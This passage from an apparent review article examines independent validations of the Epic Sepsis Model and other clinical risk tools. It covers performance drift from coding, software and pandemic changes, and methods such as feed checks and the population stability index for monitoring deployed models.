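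*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested version 1 on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston in 2023. An alert came in the six hours before sepsis in 550 cases, which gave a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6%. Counting sepsis at any time in the encounter raised these to 41.5% and 31.4%, but in half of the 2,253 encounters with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis, and the median warning time was zero.

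Ostermayer and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to their patients, who were mostly Hispanic or Black, had low incomes, and probably differed from the patients in Epic's development data. That is possible, but they did not compare the tool's accuracy between groups. They also note that Epic defined sepsis differently than they did, and they cannot tell from their data which difference mattered more.

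### What changed in version 2

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began work on version 2 in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees, a different machine learning method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Hospitals can train it on their own records.

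Epic now defines sepsis by Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. Wong and colleagues list version 1's use of antibiotics as an input among its weaknesses, and say that version 2 addressed earlier concerns about method. According to Dutta and colleagues, version 2 still uses drugs given to the patient as inputs.

The new definition still depends on clinicians' behaviour, because researchers who apply Sepsis-3 to records treat an infection as suspected when a doctor has ordered both a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected does not count as a case, and an alert for that patient counts as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A validation using this definition can show that a tool warns doctors earlier about patients they will eventually treat, but not that it finds patients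 they would miss.

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 after four health systems had trained it on their own data and put it into use, with 227,091 encounters in all. Version 1 ran silently on the same patients. They set the threshold at each site so that the tool flagged 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis:

| Site | AUROC | AUROC before any suspicious order | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases left out for lack of a blood count |
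|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 20.0% |

Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, and version 2 did better at every site. Version 2 also kept nearly all its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, a restriction under which version 1 had failed. False alarms remained common, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

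The last column shows the clearest data problem in any of these studies. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, because the scores vary too much without one. This meant leaving out everyone who developed sepsis in that hour. If those patients count as missed, the tool at Michigan flagged about 42% of all sepsis cases, not 60%. Some of the patients left out were probably septic on arrival, so a perfect tool could not have given them even an hour's warning. But the number left out depends on how fast a hospital takes and analyses blood, and the AUROC does not reflect it.

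### The same scores, judged in different ways

Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently at nine hospitals around Boston between March and August 2024, after training it on local data. They checked the scores for 198,494 encounters against three definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3, the CDC's surveillance definition, and one based on SEP-1, the US government's quality measure for sepsis care.

| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
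|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| CDC surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The patients, data and model were identical, so the 0.09 difference in AUROC came from the definition of sepsis alone. The definition with the highest AUROC did not have the highest positive predictive value. At a threshold of 9, the tool flagged 21.2% of encounters, and 11.4% of these had sepsis under Sepsis-3. Under SEP-1, at most about 6% of them could have had sepsis, because only 2,366 encounters met that definition.

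The mix of patients mattered even more. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the Sepsis-3 AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. The 0.63 from 2021 covered hospital stays, so comparing it with version 2's headline figures overstates the improvement.

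Dutta and colleagues report that accuracy did not fall significantly when they used only scores from before clinicians acted. This holds for cultures and antibiotics, but in their results the Sepsis-3 AUROC fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. The area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of accuracy, rose at the same cut-off. This suggests that the analysis covered a different and sicker group, so the fall in AUROC may not be due to leakage.

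Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran version 2 silently at three hospitals, also near Boston, without local training. When they judged the model by one score per stay, as most studies do, the AUROC was 0.86 over 31,951 stays. When they judged it hour by hour, on whether a patient would develop sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one, a common way to reduce the number staff receive, lowered the hourly AUROC to 0.53.

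The usual method favours the tool because it chooses which score to judge for a patient with sepsis based on the time of onset, which nobody knows in advance. Patients without sepsis also had shorter stays, a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days, which gave them less time to reach a high score. Yet Wong and colleagues also judged individual predictions and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours. Tuttle's lower figure may be partly due to the lack of local training and the way the team averaged the results for each hour of the stay.

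### Effects on patients

Some studies have found benefits even from version 1. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a study in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital when their doctors received the alerts. Epic (2021) adds that harmful treatment, such as too much fluid, did not increase. The model could help patients despite a weak AUROC, since an alert may prompt a doctor to act faster on a suspicion. However, Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in time to antibiotics.

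Cull and colleagues reported that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alerts began. Dutta and colleagues doubt that figure because the study compared the periods before and after the alerts began and identified sepsis from billing codes. Staff watching for sepsis tend to diagnose more mild cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if treatment doesn't improve.

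### Other tools

Patel and colleagues also pooled independent tests of four other Epic tools:

| Tool | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The Deterioration Index predicts death on the ward or an unplanned move to intensive care, and hospitals record both events in much the same way. Its near-perfect agreement fits the idea that the definition of sepsis caused much of the Epic Sepsis Model's trouble. But a missed appointment is just as easy to define, and the tool that predicts those did badly. For the End-of-Life Care Index, patient mix is a likelier reason for the difference in performance. Its AUROC was 0.82 in 215,731 adults aged 65 or over, but 0.73 and 0.71 in two small groups of cancer patients.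 These AUROC comparisons cannot show whether the inputs had changed.

*Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) examines the inputs of another sepsis model, BIAlert, at a single institution where an expert unit confirmed every case as it happened. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. In some departments, white cell count and creatinine, both routine in sepsis checks, did not distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it. Scores with fixed rules lost accuracy there, while the machine-learning models were less affected. Significance also depends on the number of patients, so a smaller department will show fewer significant associations even if the inputs work equally well. The paper still shows that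 a correct value can mean different things on two wards, which no check of data quality would detect.

### Dividing up the shortfall

The gap between Epic's range and the 2021 result is 0.13 to 0.20. Several comparisons hold most things constant and so give an idea of how large each cause could be:

| Cause | Comparison | AUROC | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome definition: onset | Version 1, same stays, scores up to discharge or up to the sepsis criteria | 0.87 and 0.62 | Amount of data in the record |
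| Outcome definition: who has sepsis | Version 2, same encounters, three definitions | 0.85 to 0.94 | Time of onset |
| Patient mix | Version 1 at nine hospitals | 0.54 to 0.72 | Perhaps recording and local set-up |
| Model design | Versions 1 and 2 on the same patients | 0.65 to 0.84 and 0.82 to 0.92 | Local training, and a training outcome that matched the test |
| Data mismatch | None | Unknown | |

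Either the choice of onset or the patient mix could account for the whole gap. Their effects overlap, so they cannot simply be added together. For example, the model's reliance on antibiotic orders is a design fault, but it inflates the results only if the evaluator counts scores from after the order. Version 2's advantage also combines the effects of a better method, local training, and a training outcome that matches the evaluators'.

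The AUROC of 0.63 could be explained without a data fault, but none of these studies rules one out. Each hospital has to map the model's inputs to its own records, as Dutta's team describes doing for version 2. An error in this mapping would lower the AUROC just as sicker patients would. A hospital could measure the effect by running version 1 on both its live inputs and a checked extract for the same stays, as Michigan did with a *C. difficile* model. Only Epic's customers could do this, because the company shows them the formula but does not share it with outside researchers.

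## Replays of past records: changes of software, coding and care

The independent evaluations of the Epic Sepsis Model each covered one period, so they could not show whether its inputs had changed over the years. Researchers can look for such changes by replaying old records: they train a model on the early years of a database, freeze it, and run it on each later year. If performance falls, they look for what changed then, such as new software or new codes. They can then remove or repair the suspect input and rerun the replay to see whether performance recovers.

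Most tests on public databases cannot train a model on earlier patients and test it on later ones, because the dates have been changed. To protect patients, the curators of MIMIC-III shifted each patient's dates by a random amount, to between 2100 and 2200. Developers who use it usually split the patients at random, so the training and test data cover the same years. If the hospital changed its software during those years, the model has already learned from records in both formats, and the test does not show how much the change would harm a model trained only on the old format.

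The early and late records in a replay both come from a research database, so the replay can measure temporal shift but not infrastructure shift, which requires a parallel run to detect. The frozen model also gets no maintenance, whereas a hospital might update the code mapping when it changes its software.

### A new records system in intensive care

In 2008 Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital behind the MIMIC databases, replaced its CareVue intensive care records system with MetaVision. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues got permission to see the true year of each MIMIC-III record and replayed the switch. They used the first 24 hours of data from 21,877 patients' first stays in intensive care to predict whether each patient would die there.

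CareVue filed heart rate under item number 211, and MetaVision filed it under 220045. After the switch to MetaVision, a model that takes heart rate from item 211 receives no values, although staff still measure it. The team therefore built each model twice. One version used 181 laboratory results and vital signs under their raw item numbers. The other used a hand-made table that sorted the 181 items into 68 groups by clinical meaning and converted them to common units, so both heart rate items fell into one group.

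For every year from 2003, the team retrained the models on all earlier years and tested them on that year. The drop is the difference between the first test year and the worst later one:

| Method | Average AUROC, raw items | Average AUROC, grouped items | Largest drop, raw items | Largest drop, grouped items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
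| Neural network (LSTM) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Neural network (GRU-D) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The models that used raw items got much worse when the software changed. Retraining them every year did not restore their performance, probably because most of their training records were still in the old format. Only GRU-D, which has a built-in way to handle missing values, began to recover, and that took about two years of new data.

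A random split would have hidden most of this. The random forest with raw items had an AUROC of 0.82 on a random split, compared with a true yearly average of 0.76. With grouped items, the figures were 0.86 and 0.85.

Grouping is a form of code mapping, so the models with raw items show what happens if a hospital changes its software and nobody updates the mapping. This is an extreme case, in which every vital sign vanishes from the tool. A hospital has a fair chance of noticing that, but a partial fault like the one in SystmOne is harder to spot. Mapping also takes work, because the table fits only one hospital's records. When Nestor and colleagues tried to group items automatically from their text descriptions, it helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat but not the other two methods.

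### Replicas of two sepsis tools

In 2022 MIT researchers and the medical news site STAT replayed sepsis prediction at the same hospital. *AI Gone Astray*, by Yang, Karstens and colleagues, used about 50,000 intensive care patients from MIMIC-IV, admitted between 2008 and 2019. The models used up to 24 hours of data to predict whether a patient would meet the Sepsis-3 criteria six hours later.

They took the lists of inputs that two companies had published. Dascena's sepsis tool uses six vital signs and age. Epic's uses more than 40 inputs, including laboratory results, drug orders and long-term diagnoses. For each list they built a logistic regression and a recurrent neural network, which reads the data hour by hour. They trained the models on patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on other patients from those years and on three later periods. The first column of results shows the usual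 random split across all years:

| Inputs | Method | Random split | 2008–10 | 2011–13 | 2014–16 | 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's list | Neural network | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic's list | Logistic regression | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Epic's list without diagnosis codes | Neural network | 0.783 | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic's list without diagnosis codes | Logistic regression | 0.669 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
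| Dascena's list | Neural network | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Dascena's list | Logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

The neural network with Epic's inputs scored 0.525 at the end of the decade, little better than guessing. The likely cause was the hospital's move from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes in October 2015. The model was trained on data from 2008–2010, which contained only ICD-9 codes, so after the switch it could no longer identify diabetes, heart failure or any of the other seven diagnoses on the list.

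To test this, the team removed the nine diagnoses and retrained the models. The network's final AUROC rose from 0.525 to 0.671, and its fall over the decade shrank from 0.20 to about 0.05. The diagnoses had added almost nothing to its accuracy in the random split.

Removing the codes made little difference to the logistic regression. Its AUROC fell by 0.08 over the decade either way, ending at 0.633 without the codes and 0.626 with them. Yang and colleagues conclude that the new codes were a major cause of the decline in the models with Epic's inputs, but their results support this only for the network. An additive model may be less affected because a missing code removes only that code's contribution, while a network may have learned combinations of inputs that no longer hold.

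The rest of the decline must have another cause. The team found that doctors took fewer microbiology samples in the first ten hours of a stay. Between the first and last periods, swabs fell by 57% and screening tests for MRSA, a resistant bacterium, fell by 86%. The average onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours into the stay. Because Sepsis-3 depends on doctors' orders, a change in testing habits can move the recorded onset even if patients fall ill at the same time as before.

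These results come from replicas and do not measure the commercial products. The real tools' weights were not public, so the team fitted its own models to one hospital's patients. The first version of Epic's tool was a logistic regression, so its closest replica is the logistic regression, which fell from 0.706 to 0.626. The much-quoted fall to 0.525 came from a method that version did not use. The replicas also used MIMIC's discharge codes, which a live tool would not have had. The replay assumed that nobody retrained the model or added the ICD-10 codes to its mapping, so it shows what can happen to a model left unmaintained for ten years.

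### Codes that change their meaning

Codes can also change meaning without a change of code system. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study of American hospitals around the time when Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups. Recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while the recorded death rate among sepsis patients fell. This pattern fits hospitals coding milder cases as sepsis better than it fits an epidemic. A tool that uses a past sepsis diagnosis as an input would treat many more people as high-risk after such a change.

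The change can also be gradual. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025) describes a study of Medicare hospital claims from 2016 to 2018. Patients whose first code was for a specific illness such as Alzheimer's disease tended to receive the code for unspecified dementia in later admissions. A model that looks for the specific code in the latest admission would miss these patients, even though they still had the specific illness. The researchers propose adjusting each prediction according to how reliable the patient's codes seem. They have tested this only on synthetic records and say it needs testing on real ones.

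### Calibration drift

When patients and care change slowly, a model often ranks patients as well as before while its predicted risks drift away from the true ones. In a 2017 study summarised by Van Calster and colleagues, Davis and colleagues built several models to predict kidney injury in hospital from 2003 VA admissions and replayed them on admissions up to 2012. AUROC stayed at around 0.75, but every model overstated the risk by more each year. The rate of kidney injury had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2%, and patients had become older and more likely to have cancer or diabetes. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a comparison of seven methods on VA admissions, also found stable ranking and worsening calibration, though random forests and neural networks drifted less than regression models.

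EuroSCORE, a formula for the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, drifted much further. Across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, these were the averages:

| | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted deaths | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed deaths | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| O/E ratio | 0.73 | 0.37 |

Better surgery can explain why fewer patients died, but not why the predictions rose. Recorded risk factors must have become more common. The averages do not show whether surgeons operated on sicker patients or hospitals recorded the same illnesses more thoroughly, which would be a change in the data alone.

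More recent replays compare ways of slowing the decline. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* looked at tasks where performance fell over time. After five to nine years, a regression based on counts of codes had lost 7% of its AUROC, and a large network pretrained on unlabelled records had lost 3%. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) tested models trained at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, on records from Duke in North Carolina. A model fitted to only one year of data lost 11.5% of its performance in two years, while the paper's own method, ADAPT, lost 2.6%. The method that declined least over eight years lost 1.8%, but it started with the lowest accuracy. A hospital that can retrain often may therefore prefer a model that starts out more accurate, even if it declines faster.

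### The Covid-19 pandemic

The pandemic provided a natural experiment, because patients and care changed within weeks while tools kept running. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts at four health systems, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day:

| | Three weeks before first Covid-19 case | Three weeks after |
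|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That would raise the share of patients with an alert, but not the number. The extra 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients who were very ill, or whose Covid-19 resembled sepsis in the data the model used.

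The University of Michigan's hospital paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses reported too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the letter that Finlayson's supplement accompanies, calls the alerts spurious and says that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This is plausible, because a fever in spring 2020 often meant a virus. But the study that counted alerts at 24 hospitals did not check how many were correct, and its authors point out that even accurate alerts can overwhelm staff. The pause was a sensible response to the workload, but weak evidence that the model had become less accurate.

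There is better evidence for a cancer model in Pennsylvania. Conversation Connect uses 159 items from the previous six months of the record to predict whether an outpatient with cancer will die within 180 days. Since 2019 it has prompted doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes with patients whose risk is at least 10%. Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, studied 237,336 appointments:

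| | January 2019 to February 2020 | June to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 59.0% | 42.5% |
| Appointments flagged as high-risk | 34.7% | 28.2% |
| Appointments by telemedicine | 0.01% | 26.4% |
| Appointments with no earlier blood tests | 17.7% | 24.1% |

Overall mortality was similar in the two periods, so the model was missing patients whom it would previously have flagged. The average score was 1.5% for appointments with no earlier blood tests and 14.0% for the others. Before the pandemic, doctors were probably not worried about a patient without tests. During it, many patients stayed away from the laboratory, and the model seems to have given them low scores because their results were missing.

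By a rough calculation, the missing tests could explain about two fifths of the fall in the share of appointments flagged. If the model never flagged a patient without tests and flagged 42% of the others in both periods, the rise in appointments without tests would lower the share from 34.7% to 32.0%. The rest of the fall could come from patients who had some tests but fewer than usual, or from other changes in care. Nobody had entered a wrong value, so a check for implausible results would have found nothing, but a count of missing results would have risen.

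A replay can easily make a model seem to have got worse when the world has changed, as with the VA's Care Assessment Needs score. This logistic regression ranks more than 5 million veterans by their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied its original weights to records from each December between 2016 and 2020 and found no significant change up to 2018. But among veterans in the top tenth, the positive predictive value fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, with an estimated 18,288 more false positives.

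The score always flags 10% of patients, and in both years it caught about 48% of the events, but the event rate fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. At the lower rate, the positive predictive value would be 0.48 × 3.0 / 10, or 14.4%, so the change in event rate accounts for nearly all of the fall in positive predictive value. Many veterans avoided hospital during the pandemic, so fewer flagged patients had an admission.

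Kolla and colleagues also found that 19 inputs had shifted, most of them measures of visits, telehealth and laboratory tests. When they retrained the model without these inputs, the decline was just as large, which fits the simpler explanation. AUROC was stable, but calibration was poor among the patients with the highest scores. The shift matters for the VA's statistics because some of its offices track how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care. Of the flagged patients who had a palliative care visit, 61% in the 2018 group and 69% in the 2020 group had no hospital admission or death in the next 90 days.

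### Tools that held steady

Some tools lost little performance over the same years. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues trained models of delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at two German hospitals on earlier records and replayed them on later ones, up to 2021. AUROC did not differ significantly between years for any model at either hospital. These are results at discharge, as in the same team's live test.

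Their paper concludes that alerts did not surge during the pandemic, but at one hospital the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the rate of sepsis stayed at about 1.7%. The increase was gradual and began before Covid-19, and the researchers think it came from longer records with more observations per patient. Staff would have had to deal with about 45% more alerts, although the model's AUROC had hardly changed. At the other hospital, alerts remained stable.

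*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a tool that supports decisions about blood cultures, from October 2021 to September 2022. Its AUROC was 0.78, within the 0.75 to 0.81 range of the original validations, and its calibration did not change. This was despite 328 Covid-19 patients in the year's data, when the developers had trained the tool without any. However, the follow-up lasted only a year, and the tool started after the most abrupt changes of 2020.

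A stable AUROC can also mislead when the event is rare. At a single hospital, *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* tested models that predict death after surgery, which happens in about 1% of operations. For some models, AUROC hardly changed during the pandemic, but the balance between catching deaths and raising false alarms became much worse. The first wave brought few patients, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

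### Notes written by AI

More recently, some doctors have begun using AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. *Beyond human ears* cites a health system where more than 7,000 physicians used them in 2.5 million patient encounters over 14 months. Risk tools that read diagnosis codes or free text now take some of their input from these drafts, though their developers usually trained them on notes that people wrote.

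The codes already look different in some places. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* compared primary care visits with an AI scribe, with a human scribe working remotely, and with no scribe:

| Visits | With a depression code | With an antidepressant prescribed |
|---|---|---|
| AI scribe | 9% | 5% |
| Human scribe | 12% | 6% |
| No scribe, same period | 12% | 6% |
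| No scribe, before the AI scribe arrived | 11% | 6% |

The differences in codes were statistically significant and those in prescriptions were not. If the patients were equally depressed, about a quarter of the usual codes were missing from visits with an AI scribe. But doctors were apparently not assigned to scribes at random, and those who use them may see different patients or code differently even without a scribe. The effect on a tool would also depend on how far back it searches, because a tool that uses only recent visits could miss a depression code that appears earlier in the record.

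Commercial pressure pushes in the opposite direction. A *Policy brief* on AI scribes and the "coding arms race" reports that vendors now sell the scribes partly as a way to increase revenue, through notes that support more complex codes and longer lists of diagnoses. If a scribe adds diagnoses that doctors used to leave out, patients will appear sicker in their records, and a tool built on older records will overstate their risk. A hospital's scores might therefore rise with one scribe and fall with another.

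The text of clinical notes is changing as well. In one emergency department, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that notes written with a scribe were about 690 characters shorter, after adjustment for how ill the patients were. The missing text may have been only padding, or it may have included details that a text-reading model relies on. None of these studies ran a risk tool on the notes. A hospital could do so by recording consultations, having a doctor and an AI scribe each write a note for every patient, and comparing the tool's scores on the two notes.

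## Tests of monitoring: input checks, drift statistics and outcome tracking

Monitoring is meant to find a change while the tool is in use, rather than years later in a replay, so that staff can repair the data or stop relying on the score. A hospital can do this in four ways, each of which catches faults that the others miss. It can check values as staff type them, check the data on their way to the tool, compare recent inputs and scores with those of an earlier period, or compare scores with patients' later outcomes.

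### Checks at data entry

A range check compares a value with fixed limits, while a consistency check compares it with other data in the record, such as the patient's age or previous weight. A range check would reject Liam Thorp's height of 6.2 cm but accept Alexander Reid's weight of 145 kg, which only a consistency check could have flagged.

The expert evidence in Longstaff's report favoured rules of this kind, but it was an opinion about design, not a test result. The 260 mistyped glucose readings that Mays and Mathias found give a rough idea of what such rules could catch. A rule that accepts only numbers would have stopped 37 of them (14%). Another 37 were wrong by more than 20%, and a range check would have stopped only the few that were hardly possible in a living patient, such as 13 typed for 132. If the clerk had typed 232, the check would have accepted it. The other 186 errors were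 too small for either rule to catch, though small errors also matter less.

Entry checks miss believable but false values, such as the suspect 36.0 °C temperatures in Oxford. They also miss correct readings entered in the wrong patient's record and any error introduced after the value is stored, including every fault in code mapping.

### Checks on the feed

Useful checks on the data reaching the tool are simple. They track the share of patients missing each input, the typical value of each measurement, the age of the latest reading, and the share of patients with each diagnosis. If a new interface sends glucose in mmol/L to a tool that expects mg/dL, the typical value drops from about 100 to about 5.6 overnight. Checks at data entry could not catch this, because staff entered nothing wrong.

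Counting diagnoses would reveal the fault that hides diabetes codes, even in a small group. Among 1,000 patients, chance moves the share with a diabetes code by about one percentage point, so the drop from 10% to 5% is far outside the normal range.

A count of patients recorded with each condition needs something to compare with. If a hospital uses only its own past figures, it cannot find a fault that has been there from the start, and TPP said that some QRISK2 codes were missing before the tool went into SystmOne. For a new installation, the share of patients with each condition in the development data or at other practices would be a better comparison, though a rough one, because the true share of patients with diabetes, for example, varies between practices.

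Reconciliation compares the values the tool used with the values in the record for the same patients. Staff could do this by hand for a random sample. A sample of 200 is almost certain to include an affected patient if a fault affects 5% of patients, but will miss the fault about two times in three if it affects one patient in 500. Reconciliation also cannot detect errors in the record itself.

Some changes are known in advance. *Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Health* recommends that hospitals track new and withdrawn ICD codes as well as accuracy. Before the 2015 switch to ICD-10, this would have warned the owner of any model trained on ICD-9 codes. For laboratory data, *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists new reagent batches and analysers among the changes to watch for, and advises reassessing a tool whenever someone alters an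 input mapping.

The best evidence for feed checks comes from *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), a study of four tools at one large healthcare organisation over 18 to 24 months. The tools and their thresholds did not change in that time. For each month, the study compared accuracy with the share of expected inputs missing when the tool ran and with how late the data arrived.

| Tool | Wait for outcomes | AUROC at validation, in the first six months, and later | Calibration slope in the same periods |
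|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 1 to 3 days | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 3 to 14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 2 to 8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Bad outcome after a scan | 7 to 30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

Months with more missing inputs had worse calibration slopes for all four tools. The standardised association ranged from −0.21 to −0.42, compared with −0.03 to −0.06 for changes in patient demographics. In the two hospital tools, missing data increased most for recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and forms that staff had not finished.

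Kopanitsa concludes that calibration tends to worsen before AUROC does. This was true of the first three tools, but in the scan tool AUROC had already dropped by 0.03 in the first six months, while the calibration slope was still within the range expected by chance. The study also cannot show that the missing data caused the loss of performance. Each tool had at most about two dozen monthly figures, and a busy ward might both record less and treat patients differently. Still, the missing inputs were visible the same day, while outcomes took up to eight weeks to arrive.

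### The population stability index

Drift statistics summarise how far a whole distribution has moved. A widely used one is the population stability index, which divides an input or a score into bins and compares the share of patients in each:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Here e is the expected share of patients in a bin, usually from the development data, a is the actual share now, and the sum runs over all bins. Each term is zero if the share has not changed and positive if it has moved in either direction. A common rule of thumb from credit scoring is that a value under 0.1 is stable and one over 0.25 is a large change.

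Suppose the share of patients without a BMI rises from 5% to 15%. With one bin for "missing" and one for "recorded", the calculation is:

| Bin | e | a | (a − e) × ln(a / e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMI missing | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.110 |
| BMI recorded | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.011 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.121 |

The index is about 0.12, a moderate change. Splitting the recorded values into ten bins would give the same result if the share in each bin fell by the same proportion.

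Now suppose the gaps stay at 5%, but one patient in 10,000 has Thorp's height of 6.2 cm and hence a BMI of about 28,000. With ten equal bins, that patient moves from a middle bin to the top one, and the two shares change from 10% to 9.99% and 10.01%. The index is 0.0000002. A BMI of 45 would give the same index, because it falls in the same bin. A range check would flag this error but not the missing BMIs, because every value that is present looks normal.

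The index also misses the hidden-diabetes fault. When the share of patients with a diabetes code falls from 10% to 5%, the index is only 0.04, well within the "stable" range, even though half the diabetes codes are missing. The rule of thumb ignores the number of patients, so it can be too lax in a large hospital and too strict in a small clinic. With ten bins and only 100 patients, chance alone gives an average index of about 0.09. A hospital that uses the index should therefore set its own limits for each input. For a yes-or-no input, a plain count with a margin for chance works better.

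### Tests of drift statistics

Images have no obvious columns to count, so researchers use tests that compare whole sets of images. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at three hospital sites near Toronto between 2016 and 2020. The study's model checks for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. One monitor turned each image into a list of 512 numbers, another used only the model's 14 outputs, and a third combined the two. A statistical test then checked whether the lists from two periods differed more than they would if shuffled at random between the periods.

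When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, the model's AUROC hardly changed, but the combined monitor detected the change in the data after some delay. Kore and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to whether the data have changed. They are right, but the model had no category for Covid-19 and may have detected its 14 findings as well as before. Software had also extracted the labels used to score the model from radiologists' reports, so a change in how radiologists wrote those reports could have hidden a real decline in performance.

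Their other experiments deliberately changed the mix of patients. The combined monitor detected the change when patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the sample, but patients aged 65 or over had to replace 30%. It detected added men only with 4,000 images and 40% of the sample replaced, and never with 500 images. If half the patients were men initially, replacing 40% of the sample with men raises their share to 70%. A simple count of 100 patients would show that change, so such tests are useful mainly for changes that nobody thought to count.

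A change in the mix of patients can also invalidate the accuracy checks, as Kore and colleagues point out. Suppose a tool gives false alarms for 8% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital tests it each month on 90 men and 10 women because that was its usual mix. The test gives a false-alarm rate of 9.2%. If the hospital's patients are now 90% women, the real rate is 18.8%, but the monthly test still gives 9.2%.

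An alarm does not necessarily mean that the tool has got worse. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) made 30 controlled changes to chest X-rays, such as blurring or rotating them, and gave the altered images to two classifiers. A monitor of the classifiers' internal representation of the image raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a monitor of five of their outputs did so in 52%. The team then altered the internal representation in six ways that mathematically could not affect any output. The representation monitor raised an alarm all six times, and the output monitor never did.

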